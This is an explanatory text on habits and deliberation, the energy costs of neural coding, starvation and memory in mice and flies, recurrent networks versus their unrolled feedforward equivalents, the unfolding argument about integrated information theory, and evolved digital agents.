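Suppose a rat's stored values average 0.7 for going to the tray and 1 for pressing the lever. Early in training, the lever's true value might have an 80% chance of being 1.2 and a 20% chance of being 0.2. Learning that it is 1.2 would not change the rat's choice, but learning that it is 0.2 would make the rat go to the tray instead and gain 0.5. The value of perfect information (VPI) is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If deliberation takes two seconds and the rat earns 0.02 units of reward per second, it forgoes only 0.04 units by deliberating, so it should deliberate. If it earns 0.1 units per second,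 it forgoes 0.2, which is more than the VPI, so it should press at once.

After more training, the lever's value might lie between 0.9 and 1.1. No value in that range would change the choice, so the VPI is zero and any delay is wasted. But suppose there are two levers with an average value of 1 each, and the first is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 1.2. If it is worth 0.8, the rat gains 0.2 by switching to the second, so the VPI is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This exceeds the 0.04 lost through delay, so deliberation is again worthwhile. Rats that can choose between two levers with different but equally attractive foods remain sensitive to devaluation after long training. Daw and colleagues instead attribute this to the rats having less experience with each lever.

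When Keramati and colleagues simulated devaluation, an agent with 40 training trials changed its behaviour at once, while one with 240 kept behaving as before. The heavily trained agent had stopped deliberating after about 100 trials. The VPI depends only on the stored values, which devaluation does not change, so the agent does not immediately start deliberating again. No food arrives during the test, however, so R gradually falls. Delay then forfeits less reward, and the agent eventually resumes deliberating.

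The rule is approximately optimal only if planning always gives the exact value, an assumption that is least plausible when the task is new. The two accounts also make different predictions about a choice between two levers with very different rewards. Keramati and colleagues expect the choice to become habitual eventually, because the better lever becomes obvious, whereas they read Daw's model as predicting that the choice will still depend on planning. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

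### Habits that are hard to find

Attempts to produce the same shift from planning to habit in people have mostly failed. One early study found it after three days of training, but three later studies did not replicate it. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) tested 107 students with money instead of food, so that the devalued response now lost them money. Three days of training produced no more habit-like responding than one day. The people who kept responding tended to be those for whom the devaluation had not worked, for example because they had misunderstood the instructions. A reanalysis of data from two of the earlier studies found the same. Someone who still wants a reward can keep working for it by planning, so these people may not have formed a habit. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports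 three further experiments in which people reduced their responses equally after long and short training once responding no longer brought a benefit. Some rodent experiments have also failed to replicate the original pattern.

People in most of these experiments could respond at their own pace. If delay does little harm, deliberating can be worthwhile even for a small benefit, so the failures do not refute an account based on time. Limiting the time available is a better test. In 2019 Hardwick and colleagues trained people to respond to stimuli and then changed some of the correct responses. After long training, people often gave the old response, but only when they had very little time to prepare.

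Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, trained two groups in the same way for six days (1,440 trials), then gave them between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. One group had to learn new responses, and its old responses became 28 percentage points less common from the shortest to the longest preparation time. The other group had to stop responding for an outcome that had lost its value. On an index that allows for how often people responded at all, habit-like behaviour fell by 0.06 in this group and 0.41 in the first. People with poorer memory of which outcome went with which stimulus also seemed more habitual, which again suggests faulty knowledge rather than habit.

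The larger effect comes from the task that has less to do with planning. People can learn a changed response in that task as a new link between stimulus and response, without considering outcomes. The effect therefore shows that well-practised responses are quick, but it is weak evidence on whether time pressure stops people from using a world model.

*Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* tests this more directly with a three-step task. People appeared to plan some of the steps and use stored values for the rest, much as chess players look a few moves ahead and then judge the position from experience. Under greater time pressure, they planned fewer steps. This suggests that people mix planning with stored values to varying degrees rather than switching between two separate systems. Time pressure seems to reduce how far ahead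 they use a world model, but does not necessarily stop them from using one.

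## What animals encode when energy is short

Experimenters have to calculate a neuron's energy use from the currents that cross its membrane. When a neuron signals, sodium ions flow in, and the cell uses one molecule of ATP to pump out every three. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues used such currents to calculate how much energy flies use to transmit information. Schulz's argument that representations save neural energy lacked measurements of this kind.

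### The price of a bit

One bit is the information that settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, recorded from the same type of light-sensitive cell in four species of fly. They repeatedly showed each cell the same random flicker, and took the average response as the signal and the departures from it as noise. The information rate in bits per second is then

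I = ∫ log₂[1 + S(f)/N(f)] df,

where S(f) and N(f) are the power of the signal and of the noise at frequency f. In bright light, cells of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* transmitted about 200 bits per second and those of the blowfly about 950. The blowfly cell used about 7 billion ATP molecules per second, or about 7 million per bit. Measurements of the retina's oxygen consumption give nearly the same total.

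The fastest cells transmitted about five times as much information as the slowest but used about 25 times as much energy. Niven and colleagues estimate that energy use rises roughly as the information rate to the power 1.7, so doubling the rate multiplies energy use by about 3.2. The estimate is based on four species, which are too few to determine the exponent precisely.

The logarithm in the formula explains part of this rise. A fly's photoreceptor catches light with microvilli, tiny projections that each respond to a single photon. To go from 2 bits to 4 at a given frequency, the signal-to-noise ratio must rise from 3 to 15. If the ratio is proportional to the number of microvilli, the cell needs five times as many, with larger currents. The cell can also transmit more information by responding faster, but this requires a leakier membrane, so its pumps use more energy.

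In the dark, a light-sensing cell in a fly's eye uses energy at about a fifth of its maximum rate just to stay ready to respond. Because this energy use is fixed, each bit takes less energy as the light gets brighter and the cell transmits more. But at the same information rate, a blowfly's cell uses about ten times as much energy as a fruit fly's, so selection may favour removing capacity that a fly doesn't need. Weak channels use less energy per bit, so dividing a message among many of them can save energy. Published figures for sending one bit across a single synapse in the blowfly's eye range from about 10,000 ATP molecules to more than 100,000 (Schreiber, Machens and colleagues, 2002).

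### How many neurons can fire at once

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated how much activity the human cortex can sustain. After subtracting the energy that cells need for upkeep and for staying ready to fire, he had 3.9 × 10^20 ATP molecules per minute left for spikes. One spike takes about 2.2 × 10^9 molecules, largely because of the currents it causes in other neurons, and the cortex has about 1.9 × 10^10 neurons. The average number of spikes per neuron per second is therefore

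3.9 × 10^20 / (60 × 2.2 × 10^9 × 1.9 × 10^10) ≈ 0.16,

or about one spike every six seconds. A neuron that signals strongly fires about 50 times per second, so only about one neuron in 300 can do so at any moment.

Lennie adapted his estimate of the energy used per spike from an estimate for rodents in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), which attributed 47% of the energy to spikes and 34% to the currents they cause in receiving cells. The review *Synapses* explains that the figure for spikes was too high because it relied on measurements from squid, whose nerve fibres are less efficient. But even if spikes used no energy to travel, Lennie's other figures would allow fewer than 0.3 spikes per second, and his most generous assumptions allow only 0.94.

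### Codes that save energy

The best code depends on how much more energy an active neuron uses than a silent one. Suppose a group of neurons has to distinguish 128 objects. Seven neurons are enough if each combination of active and silent neurons stands for a different object, since 2^7 = 128, and on average 3.5 of them are active. Seventeen neurons are enough if two are active at a time, because they form 136 pairs. If each object has its own neuron, the group needs 128 neurons, with one active at a time. The table shows the total energy use if every neuron uses one unit to stay ready and each active neuron uses an extra 1, 10 or 140 units. Lennie's figures imply a ratio of about 140 for a strong signal in the human cortex.

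| Code | 1 extra unit | 10 extra units | 140 extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 neurons, 3.5 active on average | 10.5 | 42 | 497 |
| 17 neurons, 2 active | 19 | 37 | 297 |
| 128 neurons, 1 active | 129 | 138 | 268 |

Sparse codes, in which few neurons are active at a time, are better when spikes use a lot of energy, whereas the seven-neuron code is better when neurons are scarce. Lennie cites models in which the best fraction of active neurons is between 1% and 4% for groups of neurons that distinguish 100 to 1,000 things.

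Saving energy can also change how neurons encode a signal, with little effect on accuracy. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* (Koren and Panzeri, 2026) compares two networks of simulated spiking neurons, one optimised only to follow a changing signal accurately and the other to balance accuracy against the energy its spikes use. Both followed the signal about equally well, but the second fired slightly less, had stronger inhibition and varied more from trial to trial, which made it more like real sensory cortex.

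An animal can save more energy by ignoring details that don't affect what it does. Młynarski and Hermundstad (2018), in *Adaptive coding for dynamic sensory inference*, give the example of an animal watching for a predator. At first it needs enough detail to tell fur from grass. Once it has detected the predator, it needs the predator's position and speed, and the details of the fur no longer matter. Suppose there are 16 equally likely textures, eight of fur and eight of grass. Identifying the exact texture takes 4 bits, but telling fur from grass takes only 1. In their model, stimuli can share a neural response if they would lead the animal to the same conclusion. The best code is therefore coarse while the animal is confident about its surroundings, and becomes more detailed when they change. If the missing detail would never have affected behaviour, the coarse and detailed codes are functionally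 equivalent, and energy use alone can determine which is better.

An energy shortage can make a representation more efficient, make it coarser or remove it. Suppose an animal's neurons distinguish 18 orientations of a line, 10° apart, which takes 4.2 bits. The animal could keep all 18 distinctions but use fewer spikes, merge neighbouring orientations into nine groups, which takes 3.2 bits, or stop registering orientation. If all 18 distinctions matter to what the animal does, only the more efficient code preserves its behaviour, so experiments on underfed animals have to test behaviour as well as energy use.

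### Underfed mice see less precisely

Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, let one group of male mice eat freely and restricted another group's food for two to three weeks, until those mice were at 85% of their normal weight. Before the recordings, all the mice could eat until they were full, so immediate hunger could not explain any difference between the groups. The mice then watched films of natural scenes while the researchers recorded from neurons in the visual cortex.

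Excitatory currents were 29% smaller in the underfed mice (measured in 29 cells, compared with 35 in the controls), so the neurons needed 29% less ATP to reverse them. Measurements with a fluorescent sensor confirmed that the underfed mice's visual cortex used ATP more slowly. Their neurons still fired as often as the controls' did, because two changes made up for the smaller currents. The cells' electrical resistance was 22% higher, so a given current changed the voltage more, and their resting voltage was 6 or 7 millivolts closer to the level at which they fire.

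These changes also made it easier for random voltage fluctuations to trigger a spike. Neurons in this part of the cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle, and in the underfed mice they fired across a 32% wider range of angles. A program decoding the neurons' activity could tell an outdoor scene from the inside of a cage as well as it could in the controls, but it was worse at telling apart similar scenes from the same place.

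The loss also affected behaviour. Thirteen control mice and 15 underfed mice learned to swim towards one of two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. The groups did equally well when the patterns differed by 10°, but the underfed mice did worse at 7.5°. At 5°, which was harder for both groups, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The underfed mice's representation of orientation had therefore become coarser, but it still guided their behaviour.

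Leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, can reverse the loss of precision. Padamsey and colleagues gave it to some underfed mice for ten days, which restored the neurons' tuning and the decoding of similar scenes even though the mice were still on restricted food. Permanent damage therefore cannot explain the loss, and the cortex seems to adjust its precision in response to a signal about fat reserves. The title of a follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, suggests that the result may not apply equally to females.

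### Starving flies change how they remember

Hunger can also change which kind of memory an animal forms. Fruit flies that smell an odour while receiving electric shocks later avoid that odour. Training sessions without breaks between them produce a memory that requires no new proteins, while sessions separated by rests normally produce a longer-lasting memory that requires new proteins and more energy.

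Plaçais and Preat (2013), in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, starved flies for 21 hours, then trained them to avoid an odour in sessions separated by rests. The flies still avoided the odour a day later. A drug that blocks protein synthesis weakened the memory of fed flies but not of starved ones, while a drug that disrupts a form of memory that needs less energy weakened the memory of starved flies but not of fed ones. The starved flies had therefore formed the memory that needs less energy.

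In fed flies, large, slow oscillations in two pairs of dopamine neurons start the formation of the energy-intensive memory. Starved flies lacked them. When Plaçais and Preat used heat to activate these neurons and one other pair during training, starved flies formed the memory but survived for about 30% less time without food and water (36 flies in each group). Activating the neurons did not shorten survival when the flies received no training, or when the odours and shocks were presented separately so that there was no association to learn. The shorter survival therefore resulted from forming the memory, not from the heat, the shocks or the neurons' activity alone.

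Suppose a starving fly can survive 15 hours and has a 5% chance of finding food each hour. It then has a 54% chance of finding food in time. If forming the energy-intensive memory shortens its survival by 30%, that chance falls to 42%, so the memory would have to bring a large benefit later to be worthwhile.

Both memories are representations in the weak sense, because the odour alone carries no information about past shocks. A day after training, the memory that uses less energy still guides the fly, so the switch has saved energy while preserving a record of the shocks. But this memory fades sooner, and the fly then loses a record that the other memory would have kept.

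Starvation doesn't suppress all learning. After a single session, hungry flies form a long-lasting memory of an odour paired with sugar, perhaps because a meal provides more energy than forming the memory uses. *Compensatory enhancement of input maintains aversive dopaminergic reinforcement in hungry Drosophila* reports that flies starved for a day were slightly better than fed flies at avoiding an odour immediately after it had been paired with shocks. Silva, Mantha and colleagues (2022) found in *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory* that neurons in the memory centre of starved flies use an alternative fuel to sustain these aversive memories.

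Plaçais, de Tredern and colleagues (2017) found in *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body* that fed flies ate twice as much sugar as controls after the sessions that produce the energy-intensive memory. Energy use also helps to trigger this memory, so the extra sugar is not a clean measure of how much energy the memory requires. When the researchers genetically increased energy use in the memory centre, flies formed the memory after two sessions instead of the usual five.

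*When learning makes the Brain Hungry* (ESPCI Paris, 2026) describes research by Francés and colleagues that found a related signal in flies. Training sessions with rests reactivate sugar-sensing neurons that are normally inhibited in well-fed flies. Sugar eaten afterwards stimulates these neurons, which triggers the release of a hormone that helps consolidate the memory. In flies, as in the mice that received leptin, what the brain does depends partly on signals about energy, not just on the amount of fuel available.

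### The cost of being able to learn

The ability to learn may harm an animal even when the animal doesn't use it. To test this, the biologists Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for better learning. *The quick are the dead*, a study of pheasants, summarises experiments of this kind, in which flies bred for better learning had shorter lives and competed less well as larvae. Mery and Kawecki also studied the harm from using the ability, in a 2005 experiment that Plaçais and Preat cite. Fed flies that had formed the memory that takes more energy died sooner, once deprived of food and water, than flies that had formed the one that takes less. Both groups had been trained with shocks, so the shocks alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

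The breeding experiments are weaker evidence about energy. *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete* notes that breeding flies for fast development or resistance to parasites also made them less competitive, so the loss is not specific to learning. Such losses also don't always appear. *What are the costs of learning?* found that parasitoid wasps bred for fast learning lived as long as control wasps and had similar fat reserves and egg numbers. The only sign of a disadvantage was that their learning ability gradually declined once selection stopped. Shorter lives or weaker larvae could also result from genes that affect both learning and growth, without any shortage of energy in the brain.

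### Can an energy limit produce a representation?

Critics can object that studies of neural coding assume that the brain represents things and only then ask how it should do so efficiently. Models of efficient coding often minimise a total such as

J = E + λM,

where E is the error in encoding some feature of the world, M is the energy used and λ is the weight given to energy. Koren and Panzeri's second network minimises a sum of this kind. If the only goal were to minimise the energy used by spikes, the best network would never fire. The network encodes the signal because the modeller included E, and the energy term affects only how it does so.

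The same applies to Młynarski and Hermundstad, whose simulated observer has an internal model from the start. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston, 2013) argues that efficient brains penalise complex representations, but it explicitly assumes that brains represent the hidden causes of what they sense. The measurements from fly eyes don't help answer the question either, because the number of bits in a signal doesn't depend on whether the signal represents anything. A light-sensitive cell's response, like the frog's fly signal, may contain no information beyond what is in the current input.

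The brain's high energy use at rest is also poor evidence for representations. *The restless brain* reports that performing a task often adds less than 5% to the brain's baseline energy use. The 2025 review *Neuroscience of Behavior* argues that much of the brain's ongoing activity maintains representations of plans, predictions and goals, and that such high energy use would be unlikely to persist through evolution without a benefit. The energy use suggests that the activity is useful, but doesn't show that it represents anything. A fly's light-sensitive cell also uses a lot of energy in the dark just to stay ready.

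The objection is right about what these models can show, but it applies less to the experiments on mice and flies. Those experiments changed the animals' food supply and found that a representation became coarser or that a lasting memory failed to form. They also tested what the animals could do. The experiments don't show that scarcity can produce a representation, because the animals already had the machinery for vision and memory.

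A better test would replace E with the error in behaviour, so that a mechanism without representations could be favoured if it behaved equally well and used less energy. Researchers would then have to compare the mechanisms that develop when energy is scarce with those that develop when it is plentiful. This is hard in mice, because nobody can rebuild a mouse's visual cortex as a set of reflexes, but feasible in artificial networks.

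## A looping network and its loop-free equivalent

An engineer can remove every loop from a recurrent network without changing its output over a fixed number of steps, but the loop-free version needs more neurons. Because the two versions are functionally equivalent over those steps, it is unusually easy to compare the resources they use.

### Unrolling

Take a single neuron that, at each step, adds its current input to half of its own previous activity:

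hₖ = xₖ + ½hₖ₋₁.

Here xₖ is the input at step k and hₖ is the neuron's activity. If the neuron starts at zero and its inputs are 8, 0 and 0, its activity is 8, then 4, then 2. Three neurons in a row can produce the same values without a loop. The first receives the first input, so its activity is 8. The second adds the second input to half of the first neuron's activity, which gives 4. The third adds the third input to half of the second neuron's activity, which gives 2.

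This procedure, called unrolling, works for a recurrent network of any size. If the network has s neurons and runs for t steps, the engineer makes t copies of it and connects each copy to the next, using the weights that connected the original to itself. Each copy receives the input that the original would have received from its own previous step, so its activity matches the original's at that step. The resulting feedforward network has s × t neurons and gives the same answer after the same number of steps. The two networks are equivalent only for those t steps, because each further step would need another copy.

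### When the loop saves neurons

Even a feedforward network with a single hidden layer can approximate almost any function, so it is not obvious why brains developed loops. Klein (2021), in *Explaining Neural Transitions through Resource Constraints*, answers that brains compete for time, space and energy, and that a loop can use existing neurons more efficiently. If a looping network has 100 neurons and runs for eight steps, its loop-free equivalent needs 800 neurons.

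A looping network can amplify its own activity out of control, so it may need extra neurons to stay stable. If these multiply its size by c, the loop needs cs neurons and the unrolled network needs st, so the loop is smaller only when t is greater than c. The table shows the number of neurons needed when s = 100.

| Steps | Unrolled | Loop, no stabilising cost | Loop, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
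| 3 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 300 |

The scarce resource here is hardware. Both networks take eight steps, so the loop saves no time. It also saves little signalling energy, because 100 neurons updating eight times each make as many updates as 800 neurons updating once each. It does save the energy neurons use to stay ready, which was a large part of the total in the fly's eye.

Even the saving in hardware depends on how often new inputs arrive. In the unrolled network, the first copy is free again after one step and can start on the next input while the later copies finish the previous one. The loop is busy for all eight steps, so an animal that had to begin processing a new image at every step would need eight loops, or 800 neurons, as many as in the unrolled network.

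Klein also claims that although resource competition explains why a loop appears, the loop then changes which functions can evolve with few extra resources. For example, running a 100-neuron loop for a ninth step takes no new neurons, whereas the unrolled network would need another hundred. Two species, one with the loop and one without, might therefore have very similar abilities at first but differ greatly in what they could later evolve. Klein accepts that this is a how-possibly explanation, which describes a route evolution could have taken without showing that any lineage took it.

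### Loops in the visual system

The visual cortex of primates is full of loops, while many of the best artificial vision systems have been feedforward. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, argue that recurrence is a better solution to the problem of vision. They dispute the explanation that the loops have only a minor role, such as directing attention, and that recognition is mainly feedforward. They accept that any recurrent network with a finite running time has a feedforward equivalent, but point out that the equivalent may not fit in the animal's head or on the available computer.

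Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte count connections as well as neurons. If each of 100 neurons connects to all 100, the looping network has 10,000 connections, and eight unrolled copies have 70,000 between them. An animal has to learn the strengths of its connections from limited experience or encode them in a limited genome. Unless something keeps the unrolled copies identical, it would have to set seven times as many strengths. This argument from learning data is less secure than the argument from hardware because, as they acknowledge, very large feedforward networks often generalise surprisingly well.

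A loop can also run for longer when a problem is hard. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent network by Spoerer and colleagues that stops once it is confident enough about what an image shows. Changing the required confidence let it match the accuracy of each of three feedforward networks of different sizes. On average, it needed about as many arithmetic operations as the network it was matching. One set of hardware could therefore replace three, but it would not reduce the amount of calculation.

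A feedforward network has a compact recurrent equivalent only if its computation can be done by repeating the same function. If eight layers each do something different, no single layer can replace them all by running eight times. Contour tracing is a good candidate because the same local rule, that two neighbouring edges belong together if they roughly line up, applies along the whole contour. If a line can continue in three directions at each of nine joints, it can take 3^9 = 19,683 shapes. A system with a separate template for each shape would need 19,683 templates, while a network that repeats the local rule needs only that rule and enough steps.

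### Separate prices for breadth, depth and time

Most comparisons of this kind use a few networks that researchers designed by hand. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, let training choose the design. Their networks classify small images, and the quantity that training minimises is

total = error + λ₁ × breadth + λ₂ × depth + λ₃ × time.

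Breadth is the number of channels, each of which detects one feature across the whole image. Depth is the number of layers, and time is the number of recurrent steps. The researchers set the three λs, which determine how heavily each of these is penalised. Each network starts with more than it needs, with 48 channels in each of six layers and up to five steps. The penalties push it to drop channels, layers and steps whose benefit is smaller than their penalty.

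Training can't reduce a count of channels gradually, so the penalties for breadth and depth apply to the size of the weights, and they are highest for the weakest channels and the deepest layers. A network could evade these penalties by shrinking the weights into a channel and enlarging the weights out of it, so that the channel looked unused but still carried its signal. Butkus and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the activity, which drowns out signals that have become too small.

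The experiment covered 1,273 trained networks. When breadth and depth carried no penalty, raising the penalty on time from zero to its maximum lowered accuracy only from 88% to 85%. When the penalties on breadth and depth were at their maximum, the same increase lowered accuracy from 54% to 38%. Time therefore matters most to small networks, as one would expect if extra steps compensate for limited breadth and depth.

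The researchers then took the networks that were at least 70% accurate and kept those for which no other used less of one resource without using more of another. These 32 networks had 7 to 40 channels, two to six layers and 1.1 to 4.9 steps. Which of them is best depends on how heavily each resource is weighted, as with the multiplication devices.

Some networks could also adjust, for each image, how much their final answer relied on later steps. This reliance is reported as time, although every network ran all five steps. When a grey square covered a fifth of the image, the average time rose modestly, from 2.73 to 2.87 steps, even though the networks had not been trained on covered images. Across 10,000 images, the networks' time correlated modestly with the time people took (0.30, or 0.26 after allowing for how much people disagreed about the image).

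These networks are not functionally equivalent, because they can get different images wrong even at similar accuracy. Shallow networks made different mistakes from deep ones, but varying the penalty on time had little effect on which mistakes a network made. This suggests that having too few layers can change how a network solves the task, while extra steps mostly refine an answer it would have reached anyway.

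### The same states in different neurons

Unrolling a network is a stricter test of whether scarce hardware favours representations than turning the parity machine into a table, which removed the machine's intermediate states. Unrolling keeps every intermediate state and only moves them to different neurons. In the example with one neuron, the input at the third step is 0 but the activity is 2, which is a trace of the 8 that arrived two steps earlier. The third neuron of the unrolled version has the same activity at the same moment, so if the trace is a representation in the weak sense in one network, it is also one in the other.

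The strong sense gives nearly the same result. If a disturbance changes the 4 to a 6 at the second step, the third step gives 3 instead of 2 in both versions, so a momentary error has the same consequences. Lasting damage can affect the two versions differently. Suppose a neuron that should pass a signal on unchanged always weakens it by a tenth. In a loop that runs for eight steps, the signal passes through that neuron eight times and falls to 43% of its strength, whereas in the unrolled network it passes through once and falls to 90%. The two networks therefore differ in how vulnerable they are to damage, but that hardly seems enough to make one of them represent something that the other does not.

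Scarce hardware therefore favours the looping network over its unrolled equivalent because the looping network reuses neurons, but this neither favours nor disfavours representation. The result is different when the looping network is compared with some other devices. In the parity task, when 20 digits arrive one at a time, a feedforward device could pass each digit along a chain of memory cells until all 20 were available, and then combine them. The parity machine needs only a single cell for its two states, because it stores a summary of the digits instead of the digits themselves. Both devices carry information about past digits, but scarce memory favours the parity machine because it keeps only the information it will need.

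A loop also has no fixed limit on how long it can hold a state. If a desert ant kept her home vector in a circuit of 100 neurons and updated it 10,000 times on a journey, the unrolled equivalent would need a million neurons and could not register another update. A strong representation requires a stable internal state, and a vector held in the same few neurons throughout the journey fits that definition more naturally than one that moves to new neurons at every update. For tasks of this length, the unrolled network is hardly practical, and scarce hardware favours a single state that the animal can keep revising.

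### The unfolding argument

The same pair of networks is central to a dispute about consciousness. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure. Its measure, Φ, is roughly the extent to which the causes and effects within a system exceed those of its separate parts. A purely feedforward network has a Φ of zero, so according to IIT it has no experience. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed recurrent processing theory, which also makes loops necessary for consciousness.

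Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, object that no experiment could support such theories. "Unfolding" is another name for unrolling. They argue from four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it bases on what people report.
2. Every recurrent system has feedforward equivalents with the same input-output behaviour, and the reverse.
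3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart without looking inside them.
4. Brain activity cannot serve as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because how it relates to consciousness is what researchers want to discover.

Suppose surgeons replaced the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that turned the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing ones. The patient would still say that she enjoyed the sound of rain. If proponents of a theory that requires loops for consciousness accept that she still hears consciously, the theory is false. If they deny it, they contradict every report she could ever give, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is then outside science.

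Defenders of IIT accept the second premise. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which set out the third version of the theory, describes an integrated network and a feedforward "zombie" that behaves identically for at least four steps, because chains of extra nodes pass on earlier states. Some critics reject the fourth premise and would allow measurements of brain activity to count in tests of a theory. Others object that the argument would also exclude theories that tie the mind to particular algorithms, because a table like Block's could reproduce the behaviour of any algorithm.

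In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer that IIT undermines itself. If consciousness can vary while every report stays the same, it does not influence reports, so there is no reason to trust the reports of experience on which IIT bases its axioms.

### Does scarce hardware favour integration?

Another defence of IIT appeals to resources. In *Consciousness* (2014), the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch argue that evolution produces brains with high Φ because these are better at exploiting regularities in a complex environment. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020) reports that some advocates have used a similar argument against the charge that IIT is untestable, saying that a feedforward equivalent would be much less efficient and so unlikely to evolve.

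Doerig and colleagues largely agree that looping networks are more efficient. They say that brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside a skull, and that Φ may therefore well be a useful marker of consciousness in humans. But this would be true whether or not loops constitute consciousness. Limited space explains why brains aren't loop-free, and gives no reason to think that a loop-free brain would be unconscious.

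A looping network is not always more efficient than its loop-free equivalent. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, show that some systems with positive Φ have feedforward equivalents with zero Φ and the same number of states. They use "feedforward" more loosely than usual, since each part may keep its own state as long as the parts do not feed back to one another.

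For example, a tollbooth that opens after eight coins can keep count with three binary digits. In ordinary binary, the count runs 000, 001, 010, 011 and so on up to 111. The last digit changes with every coin, the middle one changes when the last is 1, and the first changes when both of the others are 1, so no digit is affected by those to its left. The tollbooth could also count in the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each digit's next value then depends on both of the others, which creates the feedback that integration requires. Both counters have three digits and eight states and take one step per coin. The ordinary one needs three links between different digits and the other needs six, so scarce wiring would favour the counter without feedback.

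*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) contains a similar case, a comparison of three coin counters with three units each. One has a Φ of 21.01, the second has 3.64, and the third splits into two smaller systems with low values. Because all three have the same number of units, a limit on that number would not favour any of them. Hanson and Walker accept that feedback usually accompanies efficiency, so the question is how often and in which tasks it does.

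### Evolved agents that catch blocks

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, tested the connection by simulating evolution. Their agents, or "animats", have two sensors, two motors and at most four hidden elements, each either on or off. Blocks fall diagonally towards an agent, which moves left or right to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Each task was run 50 times, each time with a population of 100 agents evolving for 60,000 generations. Agents that handled more of their 128 blocks correctly tended to leave more offspring.

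In the first task, the agents had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. Only the wide blocks could cover both sensors at once, so a single reading could be enough to identify a wide block. In the second task, the blocks to avoid were two units wide, and agents could identify them only by combining readings from different moments. The fourth task had four block sizes and required memory of at least three steps.

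| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a perfect score | 13 | 22 | 0 |
| Perfect agents with Φ = 0 | 7 | 6 | none |
| Perfect agents with Φ above 0 | 6 | 16 | none |
| Best score with Φ = 0 | 100% | 100% | 89.8% |
| Best score overall | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |

Integration became more common as the tasks required more memory. It also increased when the researchers disabled one of the sensors in the first task, which forced the agents to rely more on the past. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, say that integrated agents have an advantage because they fit more mechanisms into the same number of nodes and connections.

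That explanation is plausible for the fourth task, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The researchers varied the task and the sensors but kept the limit at four hidden elements, with no penalty for using elements within that limit. They therefore did not show that tightening the limit increases integration or that relaxing it reduces integration. Albantakis and colleagues accept that agents with a Φ of zero could in principle solve any of these tasks if they had enough elements and time.

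A shortage of elements can't easily explain why more of the perfect agents in the second task were integrated. Five of the six without integration used a design with only two hidden elements, while half of the 16 integrated ones used two and half used three. The unintegrated design was therefore at least as compact, yet it evolved less often. This could be chance, since a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 16 about 5% of the time. There may also have been more integrated solutions to find. Across all generations, the perfect agents with integration showed 407 patterns of behaviour and those without showed 85. The way evolution searches may explain what looks like an effect of limited resources, as with the two networks that drew the same skull.

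High Φ is also a poor guide to representation. In the first task, the agents that performed perfectly without integration had two hidden elements, each of which fed back only to itself. These agents had to combine readings from at least two moments to tell which way a block was moving, so they had representations in the weak sense even though their Φ was zero. A different measure, R, is more relevant because it estimates how much information an agent's internal states carry about its surroundings beyond what its sensors register at that moment.

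## Programs and agents evolved in simulation

The block-catching agents in the experiment on integrated information evolved under a genetic algorithm, a common way to simulate selection. The algorithm starts with random candidates, each with a string of numbers as its genome. It scores every candidate on a task, copies the better ones more often, randomly alters the copies and repeats this for many generations. The researcher decides what affects the score, so they can penalise the use of a resource or, as in that experiment, not penalise it.

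### Programs that copy themselves

The biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which processor time was scarce from the start. Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992) describes it as a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, where self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. Copying sometimes introduces errors, and programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants without anyone scoring them.

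If every program gets an equal share of processor time, selection strongly favours short programs, because they have fewer instructions to copy. Ray (1995), in *Complex Structures*, reports eight runs that started from a hand-written program of 82 instructions. Within 400 generations, evolution shortened it to as few as 23 instructions, but other runs ended with longer programs. The table compares the original program with six of the evolved programs. The last column gives each program's length multiplied by the number of processor cycles it needs to copy one instruction.

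| Instructions | Times the loop repeats its work steps | Cycles per instruction copied | Cycles to copy the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (ancestor) | 1 | 8.39 | 688 |
| 43 | 3 | 3.33 | 143 |
| 35 | 3 | 3.49 | 122 |
| 26 | 2 | 3.73 | 97 |
| 24 | 2 | 3.96 | 95 |
| 23 | 1 | 4.96 | 114 |
| 26 | 1 | 5.19 | 135 |

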